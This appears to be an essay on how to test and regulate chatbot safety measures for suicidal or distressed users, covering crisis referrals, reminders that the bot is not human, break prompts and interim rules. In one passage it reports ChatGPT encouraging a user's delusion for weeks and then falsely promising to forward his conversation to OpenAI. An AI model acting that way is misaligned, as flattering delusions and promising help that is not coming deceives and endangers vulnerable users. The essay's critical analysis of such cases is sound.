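Suicide is too rare to be the measured outcome in most trials. According to RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California*, no study had shown that crisis lines reduce a community's suicide rate, although they have existed for decades. Detecting a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 percent in the rate of a serious event, such as a suicide attempt that needs hospital care, would take a trial of 172,000 people. ChatGPT has more than enough users for this, but researchers could hardly interview every participant, so they would need health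 records.

A more practical approach is to measure common outcomes, such as suicidal thoughts, in each trial and pool the serious events from several companies' trials. But a reply could reduce suicidal thoughts without preventing any attempts. Pooling also requires companies to ask the same questions, which crisis-line researchers have not managed to do. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review, found that all nine studies of telephone lines reported a fall in suicidal distress afterwards, but measured it in very different ways.

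Developers also replace their models every few months, so the model in the trial may change before the three-month follow-up ends. The comparison is still fair if both groups receive the update at the same time, but the result then applies to a mixture of versions. The company could keep the old model running for everyone in the trial, though this may be hard to justify if the new one is safer. Birk and colleagues ask researchers to report the model, its instructions, its safety filters and the app around it, because the name "ChatGPT" alone doesn't identify what was tested.

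Areán's slides give a rule for what should happen after a trial: "Novel interactions? Back to testing." Taken literally, this could mean a new trial for every update, which no company would agree to. Benchmarks could help decide when new testing is needed, since they are good at checking what a reply contains. If a new model offers the exercise to the same people in much the same words, the old result probably still applies, but the company needs new data from users if the model now offers the exercise to people the old one sent to a crisis line. The company could also deliver the exercise as a fixed script, as Koko did with its answers about the police. Updating the model would then not alter the exercise, though it could still change what the chatbot writes before and after it.

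## What should be done with a plausible design that nobody has tested?

Suppose a student tells a chatbot that he has failed his exams and can't face his parents. The chatbot has to reply immediately, but a trial of the reply would take months. Refusing to reply would also be untested, and probably bad. Developers therefore have to choose a design before they know which one helps.

### The case for acting now

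Delaying an untested design may lead to deaths it would have prevented. Roughly 1.5 million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal intent each week. If a new reply prevented one death for every 100,000 times a suicidal user received it (an invented rate), and each of these users would have received it once that week, a six-month delay would lead to about 390 preventable deaths.

Some measures also seem too obvious to test. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes the case of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT encouraged for nearly a month in the belief that the fate of the world depended on him. When Brooks recognized the delusion and wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely promised to pass the conversation to OpenAI for review. Nobody needs a trial to know that a chatbot shouldn't promise a distressed person help that isn't coming. The Jed Foundation's *When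 Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support* calls the safety risks "very real and present", and a suicide prevention charity would understandably find it cruel to withhold help until there are statistics to support it.

Supporters of debriefing made similar arguments, and the trials then found no benefit. If the new reply caused one extra death per 100,000 uses, releasing it for six months would cause 390 deaths, the same number as in the calculation above, and without a comparison group nobody would notice. Urgency makes it worse to delay a helpful reply or to release a harmful one, but it isn't evidence of which mistake is more likely.

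Adopting debriefing early did not lead to early testing. Employers could have compared crews with and without sessions from the first year, but once debriefing was routine, few of the people running it had much reason to find out whether it worked.

But the debriefing record is a poor guide to emergencies. If the student writes that he has already hurt himself, the chatbot should tell him at once to call an ambulance. Most debriefed people would have recovered anyway, so waiting for a trial would have done them little harm, whereas the student might die. Doctors also understand well how an ambulance helps, while debriefing relied on a doubtful theory of emotion. And if he doesn't need the number, he has lost only a few seconds. The case for acting without a trial is weaker for measures less like this one. It is fairly strong for a crisis line, weaker for a breathing exercise, and weaker still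 for a nightly check-in that might go on for months.

### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Lawmakers have already required one untested measure. *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026) reports that New York's law requires a companion chatbot to show a notice at least every three hours saying that it isn't a person and "is unable to feel human emotion". California has a narrower rule for minors. The hope is that people who remember they are talking to a chatbot will depend on it less.

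Reminding people that a chatbot isn't human could plausibly change how it affects them. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which assigned some people to chat with the companion Replika, links the chatbot's effect on their social lives to how human it seemed to them. But the researchers could not randomly assign how human it seemed, so the link doesn't show that a reminder would change anything.

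In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that reminding people they're talking to a chatbot might not work and might even harm isolated people. They accept that reminders could be useful in some contexts. But Laestadius says in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* that "it would be a mistake to assume" reminders protect people who knowingly seek out a chatbot.

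Their argument starts from the fact that users already know they are talking to an AI. Laestadius told Kokal (2026), in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, that Replika users in an earlier study had formed friendships and romances with the chatbot while fully aware that it was an AI. The best experimental support comes from a study of political persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label identifying the bot as AI. At least 98 percent of every group, including the one without a label, knew that they had talked to an AI.

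A third group also saw the bot's instructions to persuade them and to hide that it was doing so, and their support rose by only 6.3 points. A notice can apparently change how people respond if it tells them something they didn't know. But this was a short chat about policy, and Laestadius points out that people can know a chatbot isn't human and still feel that it is a bit sentient. We can't tell from this experiment whether a reminder would weaken that feeling in someone who has talked to the same companion every evening for a year.

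Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also suspect that reminders could increase dependence. People confide in chatbots partly because a chatbot won't judge them or gossip about them at school, and confiding strengthens attachment. A reminder might therefore encourage them to confide more. The little direct evidence available suggests the opposite. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, 22 adults talked to two chatbots that used the same language and revealed more to the one introduced as human. The study was very small, and an introduction may not have the same effect as a reminder three hours into a conversation.

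Their third concern is distress. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) said, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", because it felt like having no one else. This supports the idea that knowing a chatbot is an AI can hurt. But the participant seems to have felt sad without being reminded, so the remark doesn't show that reminders would make anyone sadder.

The people most likely to feel this way may already be doing badly. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among users with few social ties who seek emotional support from companions. Either the companions make these users feel worse, or people who feel worse confide in companions more. If the companions make them feel worse, a reminder that got these users to use them less could help. If not, the reminder might upset them without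 helping.

The most serious concern has the least evidence. Campos-Castillo fears that someone whose only companion is a chatbot might have suicidal thoughts about joining it in its own reality. She mentions two teenagers who died after regularly talking to chatbots. Both had written a phrase used by an online community interested in alternate realities, but Campos-Castillo says it is unclear what part this or the chatbots played. Laestadius told Kokal that some Replika users had felt suicidal when the chatbot behaved erratically. But a companion that suddenly acts like a stranger is a much bigger shock than a short notice from the app. This harm is still conjecture, but it would be rare and severe, so a small study would probably miss it.

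Other experts favour reminders. According to Kokal, the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) encourages developers to build them in. Laestadius answered that most people already know they are talking to an AI. *Tool or Companion?* gives a better reason to want some correction. It suggests that simulated empathy and constant validation may gradually change how users see themselves and the people around them, though some of its proposed mechanisms are still hypotheses. If they are right, a notice every three hours seems a weak remedy for an app that otherwise behaves like a devoted friend, and changing that behaviour might do more.

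Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, came closer to testing a reminder. They recruited 46 people in places such as shopping venues and a museum, and described a Replika companion called Jackie either as having a deep mind and emotions or as a program without them. After a 15-minute chat, people who had read the first description rated Jackie higher as a companion they could bond with (P = 0.04). The description made no reliable difference to whether they thought Jackie could inspire or improve them. The paper gives the gap in bonding as 0.42 on a seven-point scale, but its other statistics fit a gap of about 0.84. (The smaller figure seems to be the distance from the average of both groups.)

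Banks and Li worry that reminders could deprive users of worthwhile companionship. A lawmaker could welcome the same result, since the law is meant to weaken those bonds. Either way, the result is weak evidence about attached users, because only two of the 46 participants regularly talked to an AI companion and nobody had an existing relationship with Jackie.

Reminders therefore probably do little for most adults, and no one has shown that they harm anyone. A randomized trial could resolve much of the uncertainty, but New York's law makes one harder because a company can't withhold the reminder from some New Yorkers. Employers who made debriefing compulsory created the same problem, since they left no group without it for comparison. A company could still randomize the reminder's wording in New York, or randomize who gets a reminder at all among adults in states without such a law, and ask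 users a week later about loneliness, time with friends and suicidal thoughts. Laestadius wants companies, which hold the relevant data, to share it with researchers and commit to publishing the findings whatever they are.

A simpler option, proposed in *Disclosure By Design* (2026), is for an AI to state what it is whenever a user directly asks. People can still enjoy role-play and get the answer when they want it. This won't help someone who is confused and never asks, and the paper finds that getting models to do it reliably is still technically difficult.

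### Break prompts

Break prompts also have a plausible purpose. Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT ran to more than a million words, and an interruption might have given him a chance to doubt what he was reading. But the closest evidence on whether such interruptions help is indirect, because it comes from studies of people at desks.

*FocusBuddy* (2026) tested a virtual pet on a water bottle that prompted 20 office workers to drink and move about. Eight complained about prompts that arrived while they were concentrating. One participant ignored two prompts while working through a difficult problem and followed a third that came just after they had solved it. In *Wearable AR for Restorative Breaks* (2026), nine of 16 participants ranked a plain break reminder last among the methods they tried, and some found it easy to ignore.

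Notices can also raise people's awareness without changing their behaviour. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flagged flattery, overconfidence and other problems in a chatbot's replies. The tool hid the flags for a week and then showed them for a week. Nearly all the users said they had become more aware of possible harms, but the researchers found no clear change in behaviour. Without a control group, they couldn't be sure that the tool had caused even the change in awareness.

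The timing of a suggestion to take a break probably matters more in a crisis than during desk work. If the student has just admitted that he is thinking about suicide, a cheerful suggestion to take a break could feel like a rejection. The same suggestion might help him stop chatting if it comes at a natural pause, after he has agreed to wake his flatmate. A timed prompt could appear at either moment because its timing doesn't depend on what he has said.

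It may be safer to start by making it easy for users to leave, which a developer can do without interrupting anyone. Skipping a prompt in the FocusBuddy study made the pet visibly sad, which one worker experienced as a penalty. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers and companion chatbots, advises that an AI should never express jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves, or prolong a conversation unnecessarily.

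### Rules for the meantime

The student still needs a reply tonight. If two replies seem equally promising, the developer should choose the one that intrudes less. An untested measure can do harm by taking time, reducing privacy or removing choices, and a smaller measure has fewer ways to go wrong. The student should therefore get a few kind sentences, a direct question about whether he is thinking of suicide, and a number he can call. A message to his mother would come much later, if at all. Because the gentlest measure may also be the weakest, the chatbot should intrude more as the danger rises, but this doesn't justify intruding on everyone.

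The user should also lead the conversation. The student knows whether he wants advice, company or a chance to complain, and the developer doesn't. Letting him choose also avoids the pressure that worried critics of debriefing. But a chatbot shouldn't go along with a user's delusion, and it should keep asking about safety even if he would rather change the subject.

He may want to describe the exam, the letter and the call he didn't answer. The chatbot should let him, but it shouldn't press him for the worst part. The evidence against pressing is limited, coming mainly from a small group of highly agitated people in the Amsterdam trial. But the rule does little harm, since anyone who wants to tell the story still can. The rule doesn't apply to questions about present danger, because the answers determine what help he needs tonight.

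Developers should prefer measures that they can easily withdraw. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which some users grieved when their AI companions received a personality update. If a company builds a nightly comforting ritual into a companion's character and a trial then shows that it feeds rumination, removing the ritual could also hurt people. A banner or a separate exercise is easier to remove. Companies should keep untested measures out of the companion's personality where they can, and warn users before changing something they rely on.

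Each measure also needs a planned test and an expiry date. Debriefing never had a date by which its supporters had to show that it worked, so critics had to prove that it didn't. An expiry date moves that burden to the people who want to keep the measure. It could also remove something useful because a trial ran late. To limit that risk, the chatbot should always switch to a plainer reply with a referral when a measure expires. An outside panel could also grant one extension if the trial is already under way.

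The people who designed or sell a measure shouldn't be its only judges. They know it best and should help to test it, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result. Elangovan and colleagues recognized a similar conflict of interest when they built their tool. By default, it checks each chatbot with a model from a different company, because chatbot makers have commercial reasons to keep people engaged. But the team evaluated the tool themselves. They published their analysis plan in advance, which helps, but a second team should repeat the study before anyone relies on the tool.

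These rules can conflict. An alert to a friend is more intrusive than a banner and hard to take back once sent, but it might save someone who would never call a stranger. The rules allow such an alert, but they give a company reason to ask for the user's agreement beforehand and to test the alert sooner than it would test a banner.

### What a law should require

A regulator could set a required result and leave the method to companies. Companies could then drop measures that don't work, but a badly chosen target could do damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a week after a difficult conversation, 5 percent of users of an app for studying have suicidal thoughts, compared with 30 percent of users of an app for people with long-standing depression. A legal limit of 10 percent would penalize the company behind the depression app even if that app's replies helped more. The company could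 comply most easily by turning away the people at highest risk. A fair rule would have to compare similar users of the same app who received different replies.

A fixed script is easier to enforce, and if it works, people benefit from the first day. But a law that requires every company to use the same words prevents anyone from finding better ones. The best compromise is probably to require a simple script where the case for acting is strong, set a review date, and let companies depart from the script in registered trials that an ethics committee has approved. The largest companies would also have to measure how users fare.

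| Measure | What to require now | What happens after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis referral | Yes, with room to vary the wording | Keep the referral and adopt the wording that leads more people to help |
| Honest answer when a user asks if it is human | Yes | No expiry, because the reason for it is honesty |
| Timed reminder that it is not human | Only with an exemption for trials | Lapses unless it reduces dependence without adding distress |
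| Break prompt | For minors, at a pause in the conversation | Lapses unless it helps them stop or sleep |

Two years should be long enough for a large company to run a trial, and smaller companies could join a shared one.

Developers can reasonably object that a script gives them legal certainty, while a duty to measure outcomes could produce evidence for the next lawsuit. A company that learns that one of its replies made some users worse has to disclose it, but it can avoid having anything to disclose by never measuring. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by limiting how plaintiffs can use results from registered trials. The protection should cover only companies that publish on time and withdraw a reply once the results show harm, so that it doesn't protect negligent companies.

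Safety advocates may distrust any plan that lets a company experiment on people in crisis, but companies already try out replies on these people, without a comparison group or a duty to report what happens. Advocates could also object that exemptions and review dates give companies two more years of excuses, and that "more research is needed" is a familiar way to put off regulation. This objection is harder to answer, because a company that likes a weak rule could fail to run the trial. The law should therefore let the regulator commission an independent trial at the company's expense if the company hasn't started one within a year.
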